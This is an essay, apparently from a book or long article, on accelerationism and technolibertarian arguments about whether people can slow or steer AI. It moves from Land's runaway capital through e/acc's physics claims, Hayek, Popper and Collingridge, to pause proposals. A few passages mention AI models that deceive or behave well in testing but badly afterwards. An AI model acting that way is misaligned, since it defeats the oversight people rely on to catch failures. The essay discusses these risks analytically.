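The founders of Mechanize think that people can hasten full automation but not prevent it. Long before Mechanize existed, accelerationists were arguing about how much influence people have, and they have never agreed. According to a post from an early blog debate, excerpted on the website Neon Vagabond, followers of the philosopher Nick Land believed that "Capital is the only agent of note", while a rival blog held that people had to help capital become something else. Its writer then asked how people would help, and accelerationists have since given very different answers.

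The cultural theorist Benjamin Noys coined the word "accelerationism" in 2010 to criticize thinkers who wanted to push capitalism to extremes. Violent white supremacists later used it for attacks meant to bring about social collapse, a use that has little to do with technology. *The no-human future* (Lê, 2026) traces the older tradition, which concerns AI, to Land.

### Land's runaway process

Land taught at the University of Warwick, where he and Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit in 1995. As Lê tells it, Land consistently attacked human narcissism, the belief that the universe revolves around us. Around 1988 he hoped that a revolt against capitalism would cure people of this belief. By 1993 he had decided that capitalism itself would do this better, because it was on its way to producing an intelligence greater than ours. He later moved to Shanghai and became a leading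 writer of the neoreactionary right, which rejects democracy.

His theory, which he summarised in 2017 in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, depends on the difference between negative and positive feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback. When a room gets too warm, it turns the heating down, and the error shrinks. With positive feedback the error grows, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. Land thinks that commerce and industry form a positive feedback loop. Trade pays for machines, machines make goods cheaper, and cheaper goods increase trade, which pays for better machines. If each round is a tenth larger than the one before, commerce and industry grow to about eleven times their original size after 25 rounds, without anyone having planned it.

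Land argues that as the loop tightens, it depends less on anything outside itself. In his view, capital and machine intelligence are therefore part of the same process, which becomes machine intelligence as it automates itself. He holds that the process's only purpose is to grow, and that mankind is "its temporary host, not its master".

Land also argues that people treat the time available for decisions as constant when it is collapsing. Suppose a legislature needs three years to pass a law. If the technology doubles in power every three years, it is twice as powerful when the law takes effect as when the debate began. If it doubles every four months, it is 512 times as powerful. Land thinks that by now "doing anything" would take too long. He expects accelerationists to laugh when people finally announce that they have to do something.

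The argument about time identifies a real problem, but it implies that people could have acted earlier, and it applies only to institutions that wait for events before they deliberate. Computers trade stocks far faster than any committee can meet, so exchanges agree in advance to halt trading when prices fall by a set amount. These halts add negative feedback to a runaway process, and regulators could write similar rules for AI in advance.

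Land's claim that nobody can direct the process is weaker, because he makes it true partly by definition. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams proposed a left-accelerationism that would free technology from capitalism. Land replied that their project could not succeed, because whatever consistently feeds acceleration is by its nature capital. Defining capital this way doesn't establish that the acceleration will continue. A fire is also a positive feedback process, and it goes out when it runs short of fuel. Land himself mentions capitalism's "retardations, partial compensations, or inhibitions", so he grants that something can hold the process back, at least for a while.

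Some accelerationists think much of the resistance comes from capitalism itself. *U/Acc Primer* quotes the theorist Mark Fisher, who wanted to accelerate the breakdown of social hierarchies, a process he said capitalism "cannot but obstruct". According to another essay excerpted on Neon Vagabond, Land expected capital to throw off its human mask, but Apple computers advertised with cutesy pop songs arrived instead. Land's defenders could answer that he was early, but the essay also cites near-monopolies such as Microsoft and Walmart, which are hard to explain with a theory of unchecked competition.

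### Unconditional accelerationism

Left-accelerationists wanted to direct the process towards a society after capitalism, and right-accelerationists wanted to direct it towards a new political order. In 2017 several bloggers dropped both goals and adopted the name unconditional accelerationism, or u/acc. They opposed political action guided by theory, which Marxists call "praxis", and one of them, Vincent Garton, called his position "antipraxis".

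Garton objected to the belief that human agency is "the guide and measure of the world". Xenogothic's *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism* (2020) quotes him at length. He denied that antipraxis means doing nothing, which he considered the dullest possible answer to the question of what is to be done. His own answers were "Do what thou wilt" and "Let go". He thought human attempts to push events in one direction hardly matter compared with the accumulation of capital and the size of the universe. This view is very close to the charge of hubris, since it combines the claims that such attempts fail and that making them is vain. But people can affect events without mattering on a cosmic scale, as a lock-keeper does when he stops a barge.

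Edmund Berger gave a fuller argument, also in 2017, in *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis*, an essay on the blog Synthetic Zero. He begins with Marx's formula for capital, M – C – M′, in which money buys a commodity that sells for more money, which starts the next round. Like Land, he treats this as positive feedback that spreads from the economy into culture and politics. Each round adds people, products and connections, so society becomes more complex, but planners need a society simple enough to observe and classify. Berger concludes that any attempt to steer must either fail or make society simpler by restricting the movement of people, goods and money and blocking new technology. He thinks the second outcome is unlikely, and he applies the argument to flexible and decentralised planning as well.

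His evidence that complexity defeats control comes from the cybernetician Ross Ashby, who built devices called homeostats that changed their own settings until they reached a stable state together. Four interconnected homeostats, each with 25 possible states, had 25⁴ (390,625) combinations to search and could settle in a couple of seconds. A hundred would have 25¹⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 140 digits, and the search would take far longer than the age of the universe.

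The result depends on connecting every device to every other. If the hundred homeostats form 25 separate groups of four, each group still settles in a couple of seconds. Real societies fall between these two extremes, since a bakery's decisions affect its street more than they affect a shipyard. A government also seldom needs to stabilise everything at once. It can enforce a speed limit without modelling each journey, and a limit on the largest AI models would not require a plan for the whole economy. Planners may still know too little to choose such a limit well, an objection technolibertarians press harder than Berger does.

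Berger permits more than the term "anti-praxis" suggests. He accepts praxis in the broad sense of acting in the world, and he sees no conflict between his view and the feminist slogan "if nature is unjust, change nature". He rejects any mass movement, party or state that tries to subdue and navigate the process, so he prefers to describe u/acc as "anti-collective means of intervention". He expects that as complexity rises, the ability to navigate will pass down to small firms and then to individuals. He recommends agorism (trading beyond the state's reach to weaken it), exit (leaving institutions instead of reforming them) and "cypherpolitics" (politics built around encryption). On this view, an AI engineer may resign, start a rival company or publish her code, and would be deluded only if she joined others in trying to set the pace for everybody.

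Berger also says that collective steering is impossible "in the long-run", which leaves open a pause of ten years. And AI has not developed as he expected. He thought size would become a liability, but OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX plan to spend up to $500 billion by 2029 on the Stargate Project, which President Trump announced after returning to office. A reader who replied below Berger's essay warned of a related danger, that if citizens give up on steering together, some smaller group may steer without their knowledge.

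### The physics of effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationists take a much more cheerful view of the same process and want people to join in. A Twitter user announced the movement in May 2022 under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. He is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who led work on quantum deep learning at Google X before founding the computing company Extropic, according to Lonsdale's *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*.

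That July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) tried to derive the movement's principles from physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start with the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation, which says that matter under a flow of energy can rearrange itself to absorb and disperse more of that energy. They infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy, or disorder. They count life as an example because organisms that copy themselves use energy faster, and intelligence because it helps organisms find resources. They describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism as the form of intelligence that allocates them. They see AI as a continuation of this series and have no particular attachment to biological bodies.

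The exponential comes from a result called the Crooks fluctuation theorem:

P(σ) / P_R(−σ) = e^σ

Here σ is an amount of entropy in natural units, P(σ) is the probability that a process produces it, and P_R(−σ) is the probability that the reversed process removes the same amount. If σ is 10, P(σ) is about 22,000 times P_R(−σ), which helps to explain why eggs break and do not reassemble. But the theorem compares a process with its own reverse, so it does not rank a civilisation that uses more energy above one that uses less. To compare two futures, a physicist also has to know how easily matter can reach each of them. For example, a library can stand for centuries even though burning it would produce a lot of entropy.

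Beff Jezos and bayeslord next draw on biology to argue that regulation is harmful because it makes companies more alike. The geneticist Ronald Fisher showed that selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. If all companies were identical, for example, competition would have nothing to select. But fitness here means only success in reproducing or growing, so the theorem doesn't show which variations are worth keeping. A company that grows by deceiving its customers is fit in this sense, and a rule against fraud reduces variance by removing such companies.

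The *Notes* add that top-down control of such a chaotic system is "practically impossible". An earlier e/acc manifesto, quoted in Santiago Cortés's *E/acc rising*, likewise states that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". Yet the *Notes* ask people to acknowledge the process and "help its acceleration", particularly by working on technologies that would move intelligence into non-biological forms.

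### Whose machine?

The investor Marc Andreessen wrote the movement's most widely read text, "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", in 2023. He writes that no problem exists "that cannot be solved with more technology", and that the techno-capital machine "may be the most pro-human thing there is". Lê contrasts these lines with Land's philosophy to show how far e/acc has moved from its source. Andreessen says the machine "serves us", whereas Land sees humanity as a host that the process will eventually leave behind.

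If Land is right, people have no influence over the process and no reason to cheer for it. But if the machine works for people, as Andreessen believes, then they can control it, just as a factory owner can run his equipment at half speed while he fits a safety guard. Andreessen might reply that the machine benefits people only as long as nobody interferes, because the benefits come from competition. That is an argument about markets, and it doesn't support the claim that the process is beyond human control.

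The *Notes* fall between the two. Beff Jezos and bayeslord would accept the end of biological humanity, but they want consciousness to spread to the stars. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* is critical of Beff, but it rejects the common accusation that he does not care about consciousness and locates the real disagreement elsewhere. The *Notes* tell readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligences, which would be clever without experiencing anything, because evolution would put them at a disadvantage, but they give no evidence for this. If a machine without experiences could do the same work with less energy, the pair's own theory implies that selection would favour it, and people who wanted consciousness to survive would have to steer AI's development.

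### From a tendency to a duty

Even if physics did show that the universe tends towards civilisations that use more energy, it would not follow that anyone ought to help. A reader of the *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should return its nutrients to the soil. The doctor may be right about the nitrogen cycle, but that gives her family no reason to accept his decision. In *What's the deal with Effective Accelerationism (e/acc)*, a commenter with a background in thermodynamics explained how gas molecules spread through a box until they are evenly mixed, and saw no connection between that and a social mission.

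The second law of thermodynamics is a poor guide to conduct because nobody can violate it. Drafting a ban on AI increases entropy, just as training a model does. A duty to produce entropy as fast as possible would be a poor guide too, because it would make setting fire to oil wells a good act.

A contributor to *What are some good critiques of e/acc* says that when critics raise the gap between "is" and "ought", supporters tend to answer that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. The contributor is hostile to e/acc and doesn't quote anyone, so this may be unfair to more careful supporters. But even if resistance is futile, it doesn't follow that anyone has a duty to speed things up. An illness may be certain to kill a patient, but that doesn't give her doctor a duty to make her die sooner.

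A better version of the argument starts from the value of preserving intelligent life. The *Notes* say that people should seek new sources of energy "in order to maintain" life and intelligence, and they warn that a civilisation which tries to stand still will fail. If so, anyone who wants intelligent life to last has a reason to keep adapting, without any duty to obey the universe. But physics then adds very little to the argument, which depends on whether developing AI as fast as possible makes survival more likely. People who want to slow AI also want intelligent life to last, but they deny that the fastest development makes this more likely. Appealing to evolution does not settle the disagreement, because evolution produces extinctions as well as adaptations.

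### Defending what cannot be stopped

Effective accelerationists act as if they could lose. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) reports that the movement presents the choice as "accelerate or die" and dismisses doubters as "decels". Lonsdale calls e/acc a "cultural counterforce" to people who want less growth or expect disaster. Opponents would be harmless if nothing could stop the process, but the warning that humanity may die by failing to accelerate implies that it can stop, at least on this planet.

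An accelerationist could reply that the tendency holds for the universe as a whole but not necessarily for each civilisation, so others may carry on if ours stagnates. This removes the contradiction, but it also gives up the claim of inevitability for our own civilisation, which is the one AI regulation would affect.

Accelerationists have a stronger reply, which Mechanize's founders also rely on, that the speed of progress can change even if its destination cannot. The *Notes* say that heavy regulation "slows down progress". Someone can therefore consistently believe that an outcome is inevitable and oppose delaying it.

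But this reply, like Mechanize's call for recruits, is inconsistent with the claim that slowing AI is futile. If a campaign that cuts the wait for data-centre permits from three years to one can bring AI forward, a campaign that blocks the cut can delay it. The accelerationist can still argue that slowing AI is harmful, or that nobody has the right to do it.

He might add that slowing AI down is harder than speeding it up, because one country can speed it up alone, while a lasting slowdown needs the agreement of every country that could take the lead. This is a reasonable point, and it may make a slowdown unlikely to succeed. But it still assumes that governments can affect the outcome, which neither Land nor Berger would like to concede.

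The reply also assumes that changing the speed doesn't change the destination. That is true on the road to Rome, but if a few extra years let researchers learn how to make AI systems reliable, or let a different government write the rules, a later arrival could lead to a different society. The founders of e/acc argue that nobody could use the time so well because planners' models are too crude, but they don't show that speed has no effect on where the process ends.

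### The movement in 2025 and 2026

The writers who developed unconditional accelerationism have mostly moved on. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) already described the old crowd as largely dispersed, and found it embarrassing that e/acc had kept the name but dropped the revolutionary hopes. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) judged that the movement had faded, with fewer and fewer people claiming the label. He thinks it survives as right-accelerationism, in corporate e/acc and on the violent far right. He blames the decline on a failure to think critically about technology, since accelerationists had merely turned the left's fear of machines into love of them.

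Effective accelerationism has had more success in politics than as a philosophy. In June 2026 Lê wrote that technology figures aligned with e/acc had helped return Donald Trump to power in the 2024 election through donations and constant posting. Trump then announced Stargate and proposed using executive orders and emergency declarations to speed up technological projects. Land's associates on the neoreactionary right have gained influence too. e-flux's *On the Recurrence of Neoreactionaries* reports that their ideology was still largely underground in 2017, and that J. D. Vance has close ties to two of its central figures, Curtis Yarvin and Peter Thiel.

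Lê does not measure how many votes the donations and memes won, and technology companies had ordinary commercial reasons to want a friendly president. But if he is even partly right, an organised group used the state to change the pace of AI, which is the kind of collective intervention Berger considered impossible in the long run.

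## The technolibertarian case: nobody knows enough to steer

Technolibertarians can accept that governments are able to slow or redirect AI, and many fear that ability. They object that anyone who tries would need knowledge that nobody has, and that no one should hold the powers required. Both objections come from older arguments about economic planning.

### Knowledge that nobody can collect

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought the dispute over planning was about who should plan, since everyone plans something. Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the facts needed to plan a whole economy exist only in pieces, scattered among the people who deal with them. A shipper knows which steamers will sail half empty this week, and an estate agent knows which opportunities will be gone tomorrow. Statistics can't convey such facts to a central office, because statisticians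 have to lump together things that differ in location and quality.

Prices let people use one another's knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive and manufacturers everywhere use less of it, even though few of them know the mine closed.

Hayek's Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), argues that a theory of something as complex as an economy can predict general patterns but not particular events. In the same way, someone who knows the rules of a ball game can say what sorts of moves to expect, but to predict the result he would need to know the state of every player's heart, lungs and muscles. Hayek blamed the inflation of the 1970s on economists who ignored this limit. They had measured a rough correlation between total spending and employment and treated spending as the only cause that mattered. Many economists would dispute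 his diagnosis. He wanted policymakers to work like gardeners, who provide good conditions for growth, rather than craftsmen, who shape every detail.

Suppose an agency has to decide whether to license a new language model. Its chemists can test whether the model helps people make nerve gas, but they can't find out what nurses, patent clerks and millions of others would discover by using it. If the agency refuses the licence, nobody will find out. Hayek's argument concerns these lost discoveries. He conceded that well-chosen experts may be the best judges of scientific knowledge, although someone still has to choose the experts. His argument is therefore strong against an authority that decides what AI is for, but weaker against one that limits a hazard scientists can measure.

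### Mistakes that people can correct

The philosopher Karl Popper attacked historicism, the belief that historical laws determine the course of history. In an outline reprinted on the blog ayjay, he argues that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, that no scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow, and that nobody can therefore predict the course of history. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains the second step by noting that if we could predict what we will know, we would know it already. This argument counts against Mechanize's founders as well as planners. It doesn't rule out every forecast, since an engineer can predict that an overloaded bridge will fall without knowing the future of physics.

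Popper explained what he thought this ignorance meant for politics in a 1940 lecture, which leontrolski (2022) reprints in *Karl Popper on rewrites*. He compared a Utopian engineer, who draws a blueprint for an entire society and rebuilds it to match, with a piecemeal engineer, who changes one institution at a time to relieve suffering that people can already see. If a piecemeal reform goes wrong, the damage is limited and people can adjust the reform. Rebuilding a whole society takes a strong central government, and it disrupts so many lives that the rulers have to ignore complaints, so they never learn which ones were right. It also takes so long that the rulers' successors may want a different society before the work is finished.

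Technolibertarians can use this argument against some plans for AI. A government that tried to keep advanced AI out of everybody's hands forever could not easily tolerate people who wanted to test whether the ban was necessary. But Popper was contrasting piecemeal with Utopian engineering, not markets with governments. His examples of piecemeal engineering include health insurance, taxation and penal reform, and he wanted society to prevent unemployment. A law that made developers test their models before release, and that expired after three years, would be piecemeal, while a company that sets out to automate the entire economy has more in common with the Utopian engineer.

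### From planning to technology

In *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), the writer Virginia Postrel applied similar ideas to technology. She divided people into dynamists, who welcome constant experiment and competition, and stasists, who want a regulated and engineered world. Some stasists long for the past, while others want experts to manage the future. Dynamists prefer a few general, lasting rules, such as the enforcement of contracts, within which people can set up more specific rules that compete. For example, one hospital could let AI read its X-rays and another could forbid it, and patients could choose between them.

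The policy analyst Adam Thierer turned this outlook into advice for officials in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He thinks people should be free to try new technologies by default, and governments should intervene only if someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. Courts and regulators can, in his view, deal with other problems as they appear. He opposes the precautionary principle, whose strict form requires innovators to show that a product is safe before they sell it. The two rules differ most when nobody can show whether a product is safe or harmful, because the innovator can then go ahead under Thierer's rule but must wait under the precautionary principle.

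The economist Tyler Cowen applied the argument from ignorance to AI in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (March 2023). He says nobody foresaw what the printing press would bring, which included the scientific revolution but also the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He thinks anyone who could run history again would still choose to have the press. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, which means regarding every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He suspects that people talk themselves into pessimism because destruction is easy to describe and it is hard to see how a changed society would hold together. He does support alignment research and has funded some of it.

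Cowen argues that "we should take the plunge". He imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land, and answers that nobody can stay put, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change that his readers grew up in is ending anyway. He also thinks that waiting would help China and that international cooperation is unrealistic.

### The argument and its political premise

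These writers differ, but a technolibertarian can combine their ideas as follows:

1. AI's effects on society depend on what a vast number of people do with it, which nobody can know in advance.
2. Anyone who slows or steers AI on everybody's behalf has to rely on a forecast of those effects.
3. People who experiment separately, and who keep what works and drop what fails, use scattered knowledge better than a central authority can.
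4. The power to slow AI is a power to coerce people, and those who hold it may abuse it or refuse to give it up.
5. Governments should therefore leave AI developers free by default and deal with harms as people discover them.

The premise about power would matter even if regulators could see the future, because they might use their foresight for their own benefit. It also connects the charge of ignorance to the charge of overreach. Hayek warned that when people wrongly believe some power would do good, they tend to give an authority new ways to coerce others. The episode description in Cowen (2023), *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, reports his view that people who worry about AI are too willing to empower the state because of a risk that is far from certain.

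In a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe earlier US attempts to restrict the spread of information and software. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that governments would tighten controls on AI to keep up with falling costs and end up deciding which research people could publish. They ask anyone who proposes such controls to say in advance where the controls would stop.

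In their examples, governments also corrected themselves. Legislators narrowed Feinstein's bill before passing it, and courts and officials eventually removed the restrictions on encryption. The danger of abuse is therefore a reason for narrow powers, expiry dates and independent courts, but it doesn't by itself show that governments should have no powers over AI. The danger is more serious with a permanent worldwide ban, because people living under a bad global authority would have nowhere else to go.

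### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know which of its effects will be harmful. By the time they find out, they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. Few people in 1900 could have predicted what cars would do to cities. By 1970 the smog and road deaths were obvious, but millions of people lived in suburbs where they couldn't get to work without a car.

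Technolibertarians emphasise how little anyone knows about a technology early on, while people who want early controls emphasise how hard it is to change later. Which matters more depends on the chance of harm and the costs of acting now or later. Suppose that changing a feature of a technology would cost $1 billion now and $20 billion once the economy depends on it. Leaving aside any harm done in the meantime, waiting is cheaper on average if the chance that the feature will prove harmful is below 5 per cent, since 5 per cent of $20 billion is $1 billion. If the chance is higher, changing it now is cheaper. Early on, nobody may know whether the chance is 1 per cent or 10 per cent. And if no later change is possible, waiting could cost far more than $20 billion.

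Collingridge's own advice was to prefer decisions that people can easily correct, which doesn't consistently favour either side. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, but a company that publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't get them back. His advice therefore counts against a kind of free release that technolibertarians tend to like. It also counts against some regulation. A licensing agency can be hard to abolish, because its staff want to keep their jobs and companies that already have licences may be glad that newcomers struggle to get them.

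### What trial and error requires

Popper recommended small experiments because people survive the failures and learn from them. A restaurant owner can find out by trial and error which dishes sell, because a dish that fails does little harm. If a single AI system could do irreversible harm to everyone, nobody could use the experience to do better next time. In that case, Popper's reasons for preferring piecemeal reform would be reasons for caution about AI.

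A technolibertarian can answer that nobody has shown AI to be dangerous in this way. That answer holds under Thierer's rule, which puts the burden of proof on the critics, but an unprecedented danger might be real and still impossible to prove beforehand.

A better answer is that small failures will come before large ones. In their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it important work. This argument depends on dangerous systems failing visibly, and a system that behaved well during tests but badly afterwards would pass. Narayanan and Kapoor accept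 that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard this as an engineering problem and expect AI to help people detect it.

The case for markets also requires many competitors. Hayek said that competition produces its results only among a fairly large number of people, and he described planning by organised industries as monopoly, which he said few people like "when they see it". Only a small number of companies train the most capable AI models. If they are racing, each has a reason to skip precautions it would take alone. Prices don't solve this problem. The price of tin reflects its scarcity because users pay for the tin, but an AI company doesn't have to pay for a risk it imposes on people who aren't its customers. Courts could make it pay for damage afterwards, but only up to the value of what it owns.

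Technolibertarians can reply that regulation would make the concentration worse, because only large companies can afford licences. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about concentration, because if many applications depend on one model, a flaw in it can affect all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. This worry is a good objection to licences that protect established companies, but it is also a reason to want more competitors, and governments may have to act to get them.

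Ignorance also complicates the technolibertarian case, because it weakens predictions of benefits as well as harms. Cowen says that nobody can foresee the results of a radical technology, yet he expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably. He could call this a bet based on past experience rather than a forecast, since people have usually been better off with new technologies whose effects they failed to foresee. That bet is reasonable if AI resembles fire and the printing press in the ways that matter. People who fear AI think it doesn't, because AI, unlike either of them, could pursue its own goals.

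Even if every specific scenario is unlikely, as Cowen claims, catastrophe may not be. If there were a hundred possible futures, each with a 1 per cent chance of happening, and thirty of them ended in catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe would be 30 per cent. Cowen would say that nobody can count the futures, which is fair, but then he can't claim that few of them are bad.

A comment on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* makes a different objection, that Cowen uses uncertainty about the long run to dismiss technical arguments about the short run. Engineers can show that a particular reactor is liable to melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to civilisation. The technical arguments about AI could still be wrong, but someone has to examine them. People may be clueless about the long run whatever they choose, including doing nothing.

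### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor share the technolibertarians' distrust of central control over AI but disagree with them about government. They think AI will transform the economy over decades, because inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them are separate steps that each take time. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first generating station, until their owners redesigned them around it.

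Safety concerns also slow adoption. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had performed well in Epic's own tests, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, though it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. If adoption is this slow, people have time to find and correct mistakes by trial and error.

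*AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that the conclusion doesn't follow. AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. Slow adoption also gives no protection from attackers, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, since a criminal can use a model to do harm without first reorganising a company.

For such dangers they recommend resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They think this usually works better than restricting the model. When someone asks a model for a persuasive email, the model has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Email filters and trained staff can stop a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it. Similarly, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders for dangerous sequences. In a related proposal, "defensive acceleration," the programmer Vitalik Buterin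 calls for speeding up technologies that protect people.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject what they call nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. They argue that too many organisations already know how to build it for this to work. They also deny that estimates of AI risk can justify such limits. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither similar past events nor a precise model, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

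But a risk that nobody can calculate may still be large, and nobody can calculate the risk of leaving AI unrestricted either. Narayanan and Kapoor respond by looking for policies that would help no matter who is right, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. They admit that this isn't always possible. Open models, for example, put defensive tools in more hands but might make a superintelligent system harder to contain. Their programme resembles Hayek's gardening, but with a large public budget, and they are not libertarians. They see no general conflict between regulation and innovation, and they suggest taxing AI companies to pay for the arts and journalism.

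They doubt that the US government is currently a competent gardener. In the 2026 essay, they say that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and that Washington has provided little of this. They also estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions can gain only that much time. Yet they accept that tests before release could give defenders time to prepare for new capabilities. If so, a short delay can be part of a policy of resilience. A hospital that needs three months to repair its software will be safer if a model that can find its weaknesses comes out three months later, provided the hospital uses the time.

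### How far ahead people can see

The philosopher Seth Lazar thinks people can foresee enough to act early if they don't try to predict everything. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, he agrees that predictions about technology have a poor record. Some writers thought the internet would inevitably trap people in echo chambers, and others thought AI-generated content would destroy democracy, but the outcomes were more complicated.

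He therefore recommends asking what dangers and opportunities would follow if systems like today's gained a certain ability and society stayed much as it is. He calls the range of futures in which people can answer this question the "technological horizon". For example, AI agents that carry out tasks for people would enter an economy that a few large platform companies dominate, so they would tend to concentrate power further. Hayek would have called this a pattern prediction, because it describes a tendency but not which company will benefit or when. A legislator could use it to write competition law.

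As evidence that anticipation works, Lazar cites researchers' early warnings that machine learning could discriminate against minorities. He says the harm has been smaller than their work might have led people to fear, because people acted on the warnings. That is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how much harm there would have been without them. Another possible explanation is that many organisations never adopted the systems the researchers warned about. Narayanan and Kapoor found that most organisations that use software to predict people's behaviour still rely on decades-old statistical methods.

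Lazar also thinks that some AI will spread much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The companies that do or fund the most advanced research also control software that every sector depends on, and they can deliver a new model to billions of people in an update. If he is right, people could have very little time between learning what a system does and depending on it, and Collingridge's dilemma would be worse for AI than it was for cars.

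Lazar suspects that even transformative AI is within the horizon, though he accepts that reasonable experts disagree. He sees a real chance that it will arrive within ten years. If it does, it will probably resemble present systems and come from the same companies, in a world that hasn't changed much. If it takes fifty years and depends on methods nobody has invented, Cowen's agnosticism is much more reasonable, and rules written now would probably address the wrong dangers. The argument that nobody knows enough to steer is therefore weakest if transformative AI is close, when people would also have the least time to learn by trial and error.

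## The case for slowing AI and the case for redirecting it

People who want to slow AI mostly ask for time, but they disagree about how much, who should provide it and what they would do with it. These differences matter to the charge of hubris, because a 60-day wait between two stages of a company's research is far easier to achieve than a permanent ban on thinking machines. Other reformers care less about how fast AI develops than about which kinds come first.

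### From relinquishment to a six-month pause

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made an early case for stopping in the magazine essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (Joy, 2000). He worried that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics might copy themselves out of control. He expected computers to be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by 2030. He proposed "relinquishment", meaning that people would leave the most dangerous technologies undeveloped and stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge, and he gave no date for resuming.

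Joy arrived at relinquishment by ruling out the alternatives. He argued that escaping into space would leave most people behind, and that defensive shields would be as dangerous as the things they protected against, since an artificial immune system for the planet might attack the life on it. Relinquishment would require action from almost everyone. Governments would have to inspect companies on an unprecedented scale, and scientists would have to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. Joy admitted that people would resist the loss of privacy and freedom.

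In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied that these technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead. Joy's reasoning also depends on his list of alternatives being complete, but he didn't consider delaying a technology until defences are ready, which is what many later proposals amount to.

Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, revived the subject in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She thought that people who feared AI had dismissed the idea of slowing it without examining it first, partly because they pictured a single worldwide ban. She listed smaller measures, such as researchers declining to work on the most dangerous projects, funders moving their money elsewhere, and laboratories agreeing on precautions. She was asking people to investigate the options, so she did not say how long a slowdown should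 last. Her list is a useful reply to the charge that slowing AI is futile, because a group that has no hope of stopping AI may still delay it by a few months.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter on AI. Its signatories, who included Elon Musk, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules that independent auditors could check. In a passage that the Longterm Wiki reproduces, the signatories also accused the companies of overreach, objecting that decisions about the future of civilisation should not be left to "unelected tech leaders".

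Amodei of Anthropic thinks the 2023 proposal "made little sense" because nobody could have put the extra time to good use. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) explains that the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or do much deceiving. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to a pause for laboratory research, but it is weaker against the use the signatories had in mind. Companies can agree on safety rules, and governments can train inspectors, before the systems to be inspected exist, though six months would have been very little time for either.

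### Bans that end when conditions are met

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported building it. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported on the statement. In the institute's own polling, 64 per cent of people agreed with this position and 5 per cent preferred the status quo.

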